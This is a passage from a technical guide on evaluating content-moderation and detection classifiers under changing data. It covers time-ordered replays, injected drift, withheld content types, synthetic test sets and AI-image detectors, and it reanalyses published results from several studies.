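| Kan and colleagues | Drebin, Android apps | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Justen and colleagues | Automatically chosen models, news comments | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Mu and colleagues | BERT, Twitter 15 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Mu and colleagues | BERT, Twitter 16 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
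| Mu and colleagues | BERT, PHEME (breaking news) | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Mu and colleagues | BERT, Weibo | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The gaps in F1 range from 0.03 to 0.45, so subtracting a standard amount can't correct a random-split score. Even the time-ordered scores for Twitter 16 and Weibo are doubtful, because the rumours and non-rumours in those datasets come from different periods. Mu and colleagues therefore had to sort each class by date separately, which breaks the second malware rule.

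Extra information about a post does not necessarily close the gap between random and time-ordered tests. In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested a model that also reads the network of replies. Its accuracy on the four-class version of Twitter 15 fell from 84 percent on random splits to 42 percent in time order. The gap also occurs with newer models. *SEROA* (2026) reports that three recent classifiers of encrypted network traffic scored above 90 percent on random splits and about 75 percent in time order.

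### Windows, training sets and prevalence

Short windows show sudden changes but contain few violations. Pendlebury and colleagues used monthly windows so that each would contain at least 1,000 apps, around 100 of them malicious. In a stream where 2.7 percent of posts break the rules, 1,000 posts contain only 27 violations, and the margin of error on a recall of 85 percent is 13 points. A window with 200 violations needs about 7,400 labelled posts. If the team can label that many only once a month, weekly scores will be mostly noise.

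After each time window, the system can add the new labels to a growing training set, or use a sliding set that also drops the oldest labels. Keeping old labels helps it recognise rare and recurring content, but dropping them helps when the policy has changed and they are now wrong. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) gives some evidence for regular retraining on a growing set. The performance of a forum-question classifier retrained every 13 weeks on all the data so far was much steadier over a year than that of one trained only once. The comparison did not include a sliding set. Justen and colleagues suspect that old comments held back the better of their classifiers, because two thirds of its training data came from before the test period.

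A replay can run both versions. The team should choose between them on an early part of the archive and confirm the choice on a later part, because a setting picked for its score on the test period has also been fitted to that period. Pendlebury and colleagues tuned their settings on the last four months of the training year.

Each time window should keep its original proportion of the content being detected, because precision depends on it. Justen and colleagues balanced their classes, although moderators had rejected only about 6.5 percent of comments. The same classifiers would have had far lower precision on the newspaper's real comment stream.

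The newest window's score is usually the best single predictor of the next window's score, and a better one than the average of all the windows. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, checked how well past scores predicted later ones for 19 open models on 12 dated datasets. Using only the latest year's score cut the average error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. They also found that performance can move in either direction, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did worse over the years at predicting scientific citations and better at answering questions about news.

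### When the language model has already read the test period

Replaying posts from 2022 through a language model whose training text runs to 2023 breaks the first malware rule, even if the team trains nothing itself. That training text may include the posts themselves. More often, it will include news stories, dictionary entries and arguments that explain what the new words meant. It won't include such explanations for words that emerge after launch.

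*HALLMARK* (2026) shows the effect in a different task, checking whether references are genuine. Many language models wrongly flagged valid references more often when the references were dated after the models' training data ended. Two Claude models with later cut-offs showed no such rise, but those references fell within their training period, so the models were not necessarily better at judging unfamiliar ones.

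*InteractBench* (2026) checks for this leak on programming problems by plotting the average score on problems released from a given year onwards, then moving that year forward. A sudden drop would suggest that the model had memorised older problems, but none of the six models showed one. This rules out a leak that ends abruptly at a particular date, but a gradual one could still produce a smooth curve.

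The safest replay uses only posts from after the model's cut-off. For a model with a cut-off in January 2026 and a label delay of three weeks, a team working in December has about ten months of usable posts. The team should also score every window with the same model version. *HALLMARK*'s results for the same two Claude model names changed between May and September 2026, even though the prompts and settings were identical.

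### Hatevolution

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of fixed and time-sensitive tests for hate speech. It covers 20 models without further training, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, several sizes of Google's FLAN-T5 and the Perspective API.

The first experiment used 3,000 English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 to 0.60. Most models got worse on hateful posts and better on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that the models relied on older meanings and missed newer ones, such as "gammon" as a political insult.

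The published scores suggest a simpler cause, which is that hateful posts became a smaller share of the sample. FLAN-T5-small called every post harmless, so its F1 on harmless posts is 2q / (1 + q), where q is their share of the sample. Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that hateful posts fell from about 50 percent of the sample to 29 percent. Combined with GPT-4o's scores on both classes, those shares imply that GPT-4o caught about 80 percent of hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from roughly 30 to 36 percent. The fall in the share of hateful posts would alone have lowered its F1 on hateful posts to about 0.63. The 2017 scores are also consistent with a sample of just 120 posts, so the 2017 figures are uncertain.

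The second experiment tested word substitution and did not replay past data. It used 341 pairs of sentences in which a newly coined word, such as "doomscrolling", replaced one word without changing the meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10 percent of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so on 9.4 percent. The Perspective API changed its label on 2.9 percent and had the best accuracy as measured by F1. A low rate alone does not show that a model works well, because a model that gives every sentence the same label never changes its label. The experiment also did not test ordinary synonyms for comparison, so some of the changes may come from rewording in general.

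Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared the models' rankings in these two experiments with their rankings on four fixed benchmarks. Seven of the eight correlations they report are negative, from −0.07 to −0.31, and the eighth is 0.19. Every 90 percent confidence interval includes zero, so even at face value these figures show no reliable link, inverse or otherwise.

However, the reported correlations do not match the paper's own scores. Ranking the 20 models by those scores gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 between the fixed benchmarks and the dated posts, and of 0.57 to 0.68 for F1 on the sentence pairs. The fixed benchmarks were therefore fairly good at separating weak models from strong ones, but much less useful for choosing among the strong ones. For the ten models that did best on the dated posts, the correlation with HateCheck, one of the fixed benchmarks, is −0.13.

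Four of the models show why a good benchmark score may not carry over to other data. They are successive versions of one classifier, each trained on more rounds of posts that people had written to fool it. From the first version to the fourth, F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.81 on a fixed benchmark built from such posts. The extra training did not prepare the classifier for ordinary change in the dated Reddit posts, where F1 was 0.60 for the first version, 0.59 for the fourth and lower for the two in between.

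All of these models are now old. The latest training cut-off listed in the study is October 2023, for GPT-4o, so that model's training period covered all six years of posts. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), the closest 2026 counterpart, covers 1,000 labelled Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. GPT-5, without extra training, showed the opposite trend, with its F1 rising from 0.60 on the 2013 tweets to 0.91 on the 2022 tweets, despite a dip to 0.70 in 2021. Hateful tweets also became more common in the sample over the decade, which may have raised GPT-5's later scores, much as prevalence lowered GPT-4o's. Neither study let a model update as the years passed, so both measure robustness rather than adaptation.

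### What the archive leaves out

A replay covers only changes that have already happened and that somebody has labelled. A platform that has never carried voice notes, for example, has none to replay. Slow changes are also hard to find because most hate-speech datasets span only one to four years, as Franzese and colleagues point out. Reclaiming a slur can easily take longer.

Gaps in the labels can even make the better system score worse. Suppose reviewers took two months to notice a code word and never went back to the posts they had missed. The archive lists those posts as permitted, so if a new system catches them, they count as false positives. Re-reviewing a random sample of posts from those months would correct this, but it would take a lot of reviewing time.

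An archive also records only one course of events. The German newspaper went through one pandemic, and a tester can learn little from the eight months of comments in the test period about how the classifier would cope with an election or a war. The users in the archive were also reacting to the old system. If drug sellers kept a code word for three months because nobody blocked it, the replay will contain three months of posts with that word. Had the new system been running and blocked the word in the first week, the sellers might have switched to another in the second.

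## Injecting controlled changes into real data

In a replay, the tester rarely knows exactly when a change began. Reviewers may have noticed a code word weeks after sellers started using it, so the tester may not be able to tell whether an alarm was prompt, late or false. A tester who inserts the code word into real posts knows which post contained it first and how many contained it later.

Researchers who compare drift detectors also need to know exactly when the data changed. According to *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026), they almost always use fully artificial streams for this, and these may not resemble real data. Injection keeps the real posts and makes only the change artificial.

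### The procedure

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, by Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, describes a procedure that works on any labelled stream:

1. Shuffle the items. The archive may already contain changes that nobody recorded, and shuffling spreads them evenly over the stream.
2. Draw a random starting point for the new change. In the published experiments it fell between 50 and 80 percent of the way through, which left enough items to learn from before the change and enough to score after it.
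3. Apply a transformation to every item from that point on, for example one that changes its label.
4. Repeat with a new shuffle, a new starting point and a new random choice of class or feature. Cerqueira and colleagues ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of change.

The repeats matter because a single run can be unrepresentative. It might, for instance, happen to drop a class that hardly ever occurs.

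For a gradual change, the tester transforms the item at position t with probability

p(t) = (t − d<sub>s</sub>) / w,

where d<sub>s</sub> is the starting point and w is the width, the number of items until the change is complete. Suppose a code word starts to spread at post 6,000 and the width is 1,000. The tester then alters a drug-sale post at position 6,250 with a probability of 25 percent and one at position 6,900 with a probability of 90 percent. From position 7,000 on, every drug-sale post gets the new word. Each post contains either the old word or the new one, and only the mix changes. That fits a code word that some sellers adopt sooner than others. It fits less well when the meaning of a word slides a little every month, a kind of change that Cerqueira and colleagues leave out.

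In their experiments, the classifier learned each item's label right after scoring it. A moderation team should instead hold labels back for as long as its reviews actually take, and leave enough posts after the change for the system to respond. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) injected changes into real streams to test the whole response, not just the alarm. Their system waits for late labels, retrains, and tries out the new model in two stages before replacing the old one. They calculate that this takes about 6,390 items from the start of a change. One weather dataset that both papers use has 18,159 items, so a change at the 80 percent mark would leave only about 3,600, and the system would appear never to recover.

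Sadeghian and colleagues also check that each injection has worked before they compare systems on it. The recorded details must match the altered stream, a drift detector must behave sensibly on it, and a frozen model's accuracy must drop at the recorded starting point. The frozen-model check also catches changes too mild to test adaptation.

### Four transformations and what they mean for moderation

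Cerqueira and colleagues use four transformations, which they designed for tables of data. Some of them carry over to posts better than others.

| After the starting point, the tester... | Moderation counterpart | Type of shift | Works on text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| drops a random share of one class | A spam wave ends, or begins if the tester drops permitted posts | Prevalence shift | Yes |
| gives all items of one class another label | The platform lifts its ban on one category | Concept shift | Yes, but crudely |
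| puts the features in a fixed new order | None, apart from a fault that mixes up data columns | Input shift | No |
| drops items in which one numerical feature is above its earlier median | Long posts disappear after the platform sets a character limit | Input shift | Only for measurable properties such as length |

Swapping labels requires more than two classes. If the only classes are rule-breaking and permitted, relabelling every rule-breaking post as permitted leaves no violations to detect, so recall is undefined. Garcia, Koerich and colleagues (2024), in *Methods for Generating Drift in Text Streams*, swap classes in both directions, so that one-star reviews become five-star reviews and vice versa. They point out that with only two classes this reverses all the labels. In moderation, that would mean permitting all banned content, including threats, and banning everything else. The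 swap is more realistic in a system with a dozen categories, one of which the platform stops enforcing.

Reordering features does not correspond to any natural change in text. A language model turns a post into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a single number in it usually has no meaning a person could name. Garcia and colleagues warn that reordering these numbers could create undefined meanings. The nearest real event is a software fault, such as a pipeline that confuses an account's age with its number of reports. A team may still want to test such a fault, but the right response is to repair the pipeline, because retraining on the scrambled data makes things worse.

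Sadeghian and colleagues used faults of this kind as decoys. In an obvious version, they replaced each feature with a random value from its range, and in a subtle version, they changed the units of some values and deleted others. They required their filter for corrupt data to catch at least half of the obvious faults and at most a tenth of the subtle ones, because the subtle version tested what happens when the filter fails. On the subtle version, their system undid some of its updates, as intended, but still scored worse overall than policies that simply kept retraining.

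Filtering by a feature works on text if the tester picks something measurable, such as length, language or number of links. Filtering can only remove posts, so to simulate the arrival of long posts, the tester has to drop long posts before the starting point and keep those after it. The tester should also check whether the filter has changed the share of rule-breaking posts. If rule-breaking is more common among long posts than short ones, the tester has also injected a prevalence shift.

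### A fall in precision with an unchanged classifier

Dropping part of a class is the simplest of the four changes, but its results are easy to misread. For example, a tester might start with 10,000 posts, of which 5 percent break the rules, and a classifier with a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 1 percent. The tester then drops 80 percent of the rule-breaking posts.

| | Before | After |
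|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts | 500 | 100 |
| Of these, caught | 425 | 85 |
| Permitted posts | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Precision | 82% | 47% |

More than half of the flags are now wrong, although the classifier labels every remaining post as before. The false positive rate would have to fall from 1 to 0.2 percent to bring precision back to 82 percent at the same recall.

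A pass mark for this test should therefore cover recall and the false positive rate separately. If precision also matters, perhaps because reviewers have to read every flagged post, the team should calculate in advance the precision an unchanged classifier would have at the new prevalence. Only a difference from that figure is evidence of how the system responded. Dropping posts also leaves fewer rule-breaking posts for measuring recall.

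### Replacing words

For slang, the most useful change is to replace a word with a newer synonym, so that the post keeps its label. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested language models on sentence pairs that can serve as a template. Each new word dates from between 2020 and 2023 and matches the old one in meaning and part of speech. Three annotators judged whether each sentence was hateful, and the majority vote determined its label.

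Some words were new expressions, such as "long covid", and others were old words with a new meaning, such as "ice" for petrol and diesel vehicles. When an old word has a new meaning, as with "snow" for drugs, the stream also needs posts that use the word in its old sense.

Sentence pairs measure robustness, so to test adaptation, the tester inserts the new word into archived drug-sale posts from the starting point onward, using the probability formula for a gradual change. All versions of an original post must then go into either the adaptation pool or the test set, not both. Otherwise the system may recognise the rest of the sentence and seem to have learned the word. If the detector is a language model, an invented word is safer than real slang from 2023, which may have appeared in the model's training data.

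Somebody should also read a sample of the altered posts, since automatic replacement easily goes wrong. Garcia and colleagues tested a method that replaces adjectives with their opposites, turning good prices and friendly service in a review into bad prices and unfriendly service. WordNet, the dictionary database they used, lists "evil", "badness", "ill" and "evilness" as opposites of "good" along with "bad", and most of these would produce nonsense in front of "prices". The method also keeps the old label on a sentence that now means the opposite, so it tests concept shift even though it looks like a change of vocabulary.

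Dated lexicons can supply the words. HALTT, which Franzese and colleagues released in November 2026, contains 19 English words with both a neutral and a derogatory sense, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet". It doesn't pair old words with newer synonyms, so testers can't use it simply to replace one word with another. They can use it to build a stream in which "snowflake" occurs only in posts about the weather until the starting point and then also appears as an insult. The lexicon provides only definitions, so testers have to find or write the posts. Franzese and colleagues suggest using the literal senses to look for false positives, for example on posts about cooking a curry.

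The dates in HALTT are coarse because they come from comparing newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024. That comparison doesn't show how quickly an insult spread, so the tester has to choose the speed. All 19 words went from neutral to derogatory, so HALTT can't be used to test reclaimed slurs. The word selection is also somewhat unstable, because language models did part of it and two runs of the same model agreed on only about 20 percent of the words. Franzese and colleagues dealt with this by pooling ten runs for each of two models, keeping the words both models found and checking those by hand.

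### Weakening one link between inputs and labels

Relabelling a whole class is a drastic change, and many real concept shifts are partial. Suppose user reports are a good sign that a post breaks the rules, until organised groups start reporting posts they merely dislike. Each report is then weaker evidence of a violation, even if the total number of reports stays the same.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulate this kind of change. They used a survey about mental health in the technology industry and a classifier that predicts whether a respondent has sought treatment. An algorithm inferred which answers influence which others, and regressions estimated the strength of each link. Together these form a simulator that generates artificial respondents. The researchers then weakened one link, the effect on seeking treatment of mental health problems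 that interfere with work, by changing its coefficient β to

β′ = (1 + δ)β.

Setting δ = −0.35 makes the link 35 percent weaker. Because treatment doesn't affect any other answer in the simulator, weakening the link changes who seeks treatment, p(y|x), but not the inputs, p(x).

Lafrance and colleagues set the minimum precision at 70 percent, and the classifier fell below it when the link was about 35 percent weaker. This breaking point is a rough estimate, with a 95 percent interval of 21 to 44 percent over 50 repeats. In one detailed run, precision was 68.3 percent when the link was 15 percent weaker, but 71.7 percent when it was 35 percent weaker.

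They made several checks on the method:

- **Does the simulator resemble the survey?** The classifier's precision was 79.6 percent on real respondents and the same on simulated ones.
- **Do the inputs stay the same?** Mostly. The distribution of ages differed from the reference data at eight of the 21 steps, where chance would produce about one. The weakened link can't affect age, so the fault probably lies in the simulated ages or in the reference sample.
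- **Does the result depend on the inferred causes?** Three other causal graphs, one of them deliberately implausible, gave breaking points of 30 to 40 percent.
- **Would random noise do the same?** Shuffling the answers about interference with work among the respondents lowered precision to 54.5 percent, compared with 68.8 percent at the end of the causal simulation. Lafrance and colleagues put this down to the way noise also destroys the links with all other answers. However, the noise run ended with every answer shuffled, while the causal run only halved one link, so the noise may have done more damage simply because it was the larger change.

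The method needs a table of meaningful signals and can't generate posts, so it would suit the part of a detection system that combines reports, account age and similar signals into a decision, but not the part that analyses the text.

### Relabelling production data at Trendyol

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, injected label changes into 137.5 million rows of data from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. The table feeds the company's recommendation system, but it contained no real outcome to use as a label, and 148 of its 158 numerical columns contained only zeros. The researchers therefore constructed a label and changed the rule that defined it. The old rule labelled a row positive if a collection of products had any visual similarity to the item it was built around, while the new rule required any similarity in the text instead. The two rules gave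 different labels for 57 percent of rows.

Two settings control the size of the change. The scope is the share of rows that the new rule can affect, and the severity is the probability that an affected row takes the new rule's label once the change is complete. The share of labels that change is then

scope × severity × rate of disagreement.

The strong version of the test changed 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.57, or about 26 percent of labels, and the weak version changed 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.57, or 1.4 percent. (Pullu and colleagues report smaller figures, at most 10.3 and 0.57 percent, because they average over the whole stream, including the part before the change.)

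A moderation team could use the same design to simulate a policy change. Reviewers would label a set of archived posts under both the old policy and the new one. The scope could represent the countries where the new policy applies, and the severity could represent how consistently reviewers have switched to it. If the two policies give different labels to 2 percent of the posts, no setting can change more than 2 percent of the labels.

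Pullu and colleagues checked the altered table before running any detector on it. The share of changed labels had to be within 5 percent of the predicted share, and no label could have changed before the starting point. They also compared the features' averages and spread before and after the change, and made sure that two measures of the change's size agreed in each of the stream's 50 segments.

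In the strong version, their best detector flagged 80 percent of the altered segments and 3 percent of the unaltered ones. In the weak version, it missed every altered segment. It also raised one false alarm in each of the eight scenarios, apparently always in the same segment, where its statistic rose to about 20 times the usual level. The researchers had changed nothing there, but the collections in that segment were 19 percent larger than average and their similarity scores 11 to 13 percent lower. The detector had found a real difference in the data, and the scoring counted it as a mistake. (Pullu and colleagues explain the difference by daily traffic patterns at one point and by a batch of similar collections at another.)

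### Where injected changes mislead

Shuffling would probably have spread that odd segment over the whole stream, but it also removes patterns that a moderation team wants to keep, including spam campaigns, weekly rhythms and arguments that run for days. Near-copies from one campaign end up on both sides of the starting point, as they do in a random split, so accuracy on a shuffled stream poorly predicts accuracy after launch. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure removes the time structure and suggest preserving it in future versions.

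An alternative is to keep the posts in date order and accept that other changes will be mixed in with the injected one. Garcia and colleagues did this with Airbnb reviews and saw a change around item 80,000 that they had not injected. They could recognise it because the classifiers' performance dipped at the same place on an untouched copy of the stream. This design seems better for most moderation tests. The tester runs the system on both copies and attributes only the difference in performance to the injection.

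Other ways of handling time also have problems. Some researchers cut a dataset into blocks and rearrange them, but *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (2023) criticises this as unrealistic, particularly in its timing. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) presents CaDrift, a generator whose artificial items depend on earlier ones. In a comparison with a real stream of electricity data, the generator's method failed to detect seasonal patterns in many of the features.

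Injected changes are also simpler than real ones. Cerqueira and colleagues inject one change per run, whereas a crisis can bring more posts, new words and overworked reviewers in the same week. A system that copes with each of these separately may still fail when the extra posts use up the reviewer hours it needs to learn the new words. Sadeghian and colleagues built one stream with a burst of corrupt data followed by a genuine change, to test whether a system that stops retraining during the corruption would start again in time. Their design for restarting showed no advantage on this planned stream, but it did on another stream they built after seeing the results.

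The choice of transformation can decide the outcome in simpler tests too. In Cerqueira and colleagues' experiments, a detector that monitors only the inputs ranked first when the features changed order and near the bottom when the labels changed. An injected change can even raise a classifier's score. Garcia and colleagues measured macro F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, on Airbnb reviews with classes of very unequal size. Their best classifier scored 75 with no injected change, 87 when opposite classes swapped labels and 97 when each class took the next class's label three times over. Its accuracy was about 97 percent in all three cases. The relabelling probably gave the classifier many more examples of the rare classes, making them easier to learn.

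## Building test sets for content types the system has not seen

Injection works only on content the archive already holds. A platform that has never carried voice notes has none to alter, so the tester has to find or make examples. The table lists four usual ways to do this. Methods further down the table produce items that are less like the platform's real traffic and generally take more work.

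| Where the test items come from | Main work | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| A known type of content, withheld from training | Retraining the system without it | The system copes with a type about as different from the rest as this one |
| Labelled data from another platform or language | Matching two sets of label definitions | It copes with different users, provided the labels mean the same thing |
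| Sentences written from templates | Writing and checking the templates | It handles one particular feature, such as a misspelt threat |
| Output of a language or image model | Labelling by people | It recognises what that model produces |

### Withholding a known type

Suppose a company plans to launch voice notes and already moderates videos, which its classifier reads as automatic transcripts. The tester removes every video from the training data, retrains the classifier, and measures recall and the false positive rate on videos. The tester then gives the system a few hundred labelled videos to adapt to and measures again on the rest. A copy of the system trained with videos from the start shows how good the result could have been.

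This is the most realistic of the four methods because the videos are real and the platform's own reviewers labelled them. But the result applies to voice notes only as far as voice notes resemble videos. Withholding several types in turn gives a range of results, which is a better guide than a single figure.

Removing a content type completely is difficult. If the tester removes videos, a drug seller's video pitch may still be in the training data as a caption, so the system has already seen the words. The tester should delete such near-copies too, and check whether engineers used videos to set thresholds or as examples in a prompt. If the system includes a large language model, nobody can remove the data that model was trained on, so the test measures only how much the company's own examples contribute.

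### Harmful memes that keep changing

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles*, withheld types of harmful meme and also tested on later memes. Their detector, RepMD, relies on the idea that people design memes about different targets in similar ways, for example by attributing a general failing such as bad parenting to one group. RepMD starts from past memes that at least three of five multimodal models (language models that also read images) misjudge. A larger model works out why those models failed and what steps a person would take to design such a meme, and RepMD stores these steps in a graph. For each new meme, it looks up similar steps and turns them into guidance for the model that decides whether the meme is harmful.

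The withheld-type test used 56,192 memes from an existing benchmark, GOAT-Bench, divided into five types: racism, misogyny, offensiveness, sarcasm and toxicity. Jiang and colleagues kept the benchmark's labels, except that they renamed two categories and moved 110 memes to another type. They tested on each type twice, once with a graph built from past memes of that type and once with a graph built only from the other four types.

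For the quarterly test, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 memes from Twitter in 2025, 500 for each quarter. Three outside researchers, each with at least three years' experience in the field, labelled every meme independently. Their average agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Jiang and colleagues used 400 memes from each quarter to build the graph and 100 for testing. They then compared a graph from the same quarter as the test memes with one from the quarter before.

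| F1 | Same type | Withheld type | Same quarter | Previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mod-Hate | 63.1 | 44.4 | – | – |
| MIND | 67.5 | 48.0 | – | – |
| RA-HMD | 72.9 | 53.0 | 51.7 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o with RepMD | 82.9 | 80.9 | 68.9 | 70.5 |

The three older detectors lost about 19 points on average when the type was withheld, while RepMD lost an average of 1.9 points over the four language models it was combined with. Jiang and colleagues describe RepMD's loss as not significant, although for two of the four models it is significant at their own threshold of p < 0.01. They give the older detectors' loss as 18.7 points, but their scores for the individual types work out at 19.4. The 53.0 in the table is also recalculated, from a published 55.0.

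GPT-4o without the graph scored 70.7 on the benchmark, well above what any older detector scored on a withheld type. GPT-4o had presumably learned a good deal about racism and misogyny in training, and the experiment withheld the type only from the graph. RepMD's small loss is therefore weak evidence that it can handle a type that is new to every part of the system. A graph built from other types added ten points to GPT-4o's score, which is better evidence that design steps carry over.

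The quarterly results are less certain, because with 100 memes the margin of error is about 8 points at 80 percent accuracy. With Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro as the language model, the two graphs gave identical scores in all three quarters. Jiang and colleagues attribute the good results to online groups, which keep reusing their own formats. Minecraft fans, for instance, replace weapons with objects from the game. Only 5 percent of the RepMD errors they examined involved memes with completely new designs, which may mean that RepMD handles new designs well or that the test contained few of them.

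### Borrowing data from elsewhere

Testers can use data from another platform to check how well a system handles users who were not in its training data. For example, they might train a classifier on Jigsaw's toxic comments and test it on labelled posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The posts are real, but two datasets rarely define their labels the same way.

Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's early moderation classifier with Perspective API and found that each did better on the labels it was built for. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. OpenAI's classifier scored 0.80 and Perspective 0.69 on hateful content labelled under OpenAI's own definitions. On toxic comments from Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.93 and Perspective 0.98. OpenAI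 had no "toxic" category, so the researchers used the closest match. Neither result shows which classifier would perform better with new users.

The gap can be much larger. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that the image classifier QwenGuard scored 84.6 on its own benchmark but 43.6 and 36.0 on others, and attributes the drop to overfitting to the annotation style and policy of the training data. Reviewers can relabel a few hundred of the borrowed posts under the platform's own policy to find out whether the content or the definitions caused the drop. If the score recovers, the definitions caused most of it.

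A classifier trained on public data can fail almost completely on a rare category in a company's own traffic. One trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 on self-harm in OpenAI's traffic. Markov and colleagues raised this to 0.281 by adding 100,000 unlabelled examples from the traffic and training the classifier to rely on features common to both sources. A version with 60,000 labelled examples from the traffic, plus some synthetic ones, reached 0.621. A team that expects labels to arrive late could run the same comparison to measure how much unlabelled traffic helps without them.

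### Templates that test one feature at a time

HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2021, contains 3,728 short test cases for 29 functions, such as recognising misspelt hate speech or not flagging reclaimed slurs. Many come from templates with a slot for the name of a group. Markov and colleagues quote two typical sentences from this line of work. "I want to k1ll all immigrants" is hateful and tests whether a system can handle altered spelling, while "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail" is harmless but contains nearly the same words.

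A failure on such a sentence points to a specific weakness, whereas a failure on a real post is harder to diagnose because real posts usually differ from each other in many ways at once. A pass is less informative because the sentences are short and tidy, and their mix is unrelated to what people post. The share a system gets right therefore does not estimate its recall on the platform.

Training on templates can also teach a system false associations. OpenAI's classifier came to flag the bare phrase "all immigrants". Markov and colleagues suspected the cause was that 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful. They looked for other false associations by deleting words from training examples until the classifier's score dropped below 0.8. On average, 16 of 722 characters remained, and about 97 percent of the remaining snippets were actually unsafe.

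In an adaptation test, sentences from one template must be kept together, either all in the adaptation pool or all in the test set, just like altered copies of one post.

### Generating new examples

Markov and colleagues (2023) also had categories with almost no natural examples. For self-harm, they had GPT-3 write texts from a prompt with randomly chosen details: the kind of self-harm, the narrator, the time, the type of text, the writing level and a word that had to appear, such as "camera". They also told it not to use the phrase "self-harm". The researchers labelled the results and used them to build the first classifier and train annotators. For subcategories that still had too few examples after several rounds of collecting real data, they gave the model a few real examples to imitate and again had people label what it wrote.

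They report a clear improvement from these imitations but give no figure. A separate set of 69,000 synthetic examples combined unflattering descriptions either with groups of people or with objects such as a black blanket. These examples raised the score for hateful content in OpenAI's traffic from 0.417 to 0.551, while the score for extremely graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. Adding 60,000 labelled examples from the traffic raised the hateful content score to 0.843, so the synthetic examples were far from a full substitute.

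Markov and colleagues generated two examples for every labelled one they had, and labelled each according to what the prompt had asked for. Adding these examples to the training data made their classifier worse. Unchecked labels would also spoil a test set, because a model asked for a threat does not always write one. The reviewers who label a synthetic test set should not see the prompts.

Synthetic examples also share the style of the model that wrote them. If a language model wrote all the drug advertisements and people wrote all the permitted posts, a detector can score well by recognising that style. The tester should have the same model write permitted posts too, ideally ones that mention drugs for harmless reasons. It also helps to use a second model for part of the test set and compare the scores.

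A synthetic test may also be too easy, since a language model may write clear, complete sentences where a real seller would only hint. The best check is to run the frozen system on whatever real examples the team can find. Suppose it catches 90 percent of the synthetic advertisements but only 24 of 40 real ones, or 60 percent. The margin of error on that 60 percent is about 15 points, so even this small sample shows that the synthetic test is easier.

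### A worked case: pictures and videos made by AI

With AI-generated media, the tester already knows which items are synthetic, so nobody needs to judge them by eye, which people do poorly. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), participants recognised 52.6 percent of generated videos and mistook 24 percent of real ones for fakes. Because generators have release dates, a tester can also withhold the newest generators' outputs from the detector, test it on them, give it a few examples and test it again.

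Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GenBench*, sorted 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date into nine groups of four. At each step, a detector trains on all the groups so far and is then tested on images from the next. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image, so guessing scores 50 percent. The best detector averaged 94.2 percent on the next group. The largest drop came with the arrival of Stable Diffusion, a major change in how generators work, so a test that covers only minor new versions would overstate how well a detector handles new generators.

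The same detector's accuracy was only 84.1 percent. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks images, but a platform has to set its threshold before the new generator appears. A pre-launch test should therefore report recall and the false positive rate at the threshold the platform will use.

Results on newer generators vary widely. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that its detector, FOX, averages 96.1 over 33 generators and 93.4 over the 14 released after December 2024, such as Sora 2 and Nano Banana Pro. The dataset used to choose the final version of each detector was released in December 2024, so it could not contain images from those 14.

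Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors on videos from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The best detector averaged 72.7. Another scored 49.8, down from 94.3 on a recent collection of face swaps and similar fakes. All nine had been trained on a 2019 dataset of manipulated faces, whereas the new generators create the whole scene. Detectors' recall on fakes that circulate online also fell between 2023 and 2025, according to *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026).

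Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet*, trained a detector on images from two old generators, then adapted it separately to each of 64 others with one, five or ten new images. Twenty of the 64 were closed commercial services.

| Detector | AI images caught | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PLM, the best fixed detector | 76.6% | 0.2% |
| Fleet, 1 new image | 76.1% | 2.1% |
| Fleet, 5 new images | 84.2% | 2.5% |
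| Fleet, 10 new images | 88.2% | 3.0% |

Adapting Fleet with ten images greatly increased recall, but it wrongly flagged about 15 times as many genuine images as PLM. Wang and colleagues emphasise average accuracy over the two classes, which was 92.6 percent for Fleet and 88.2 percent for PLM. A platform with few AI images might still prefer PLM. If 2.7 percent of uploads were AI-made, about 91 percent of PLM's flags would be correct, compared with about 45 percent of Fleet's.

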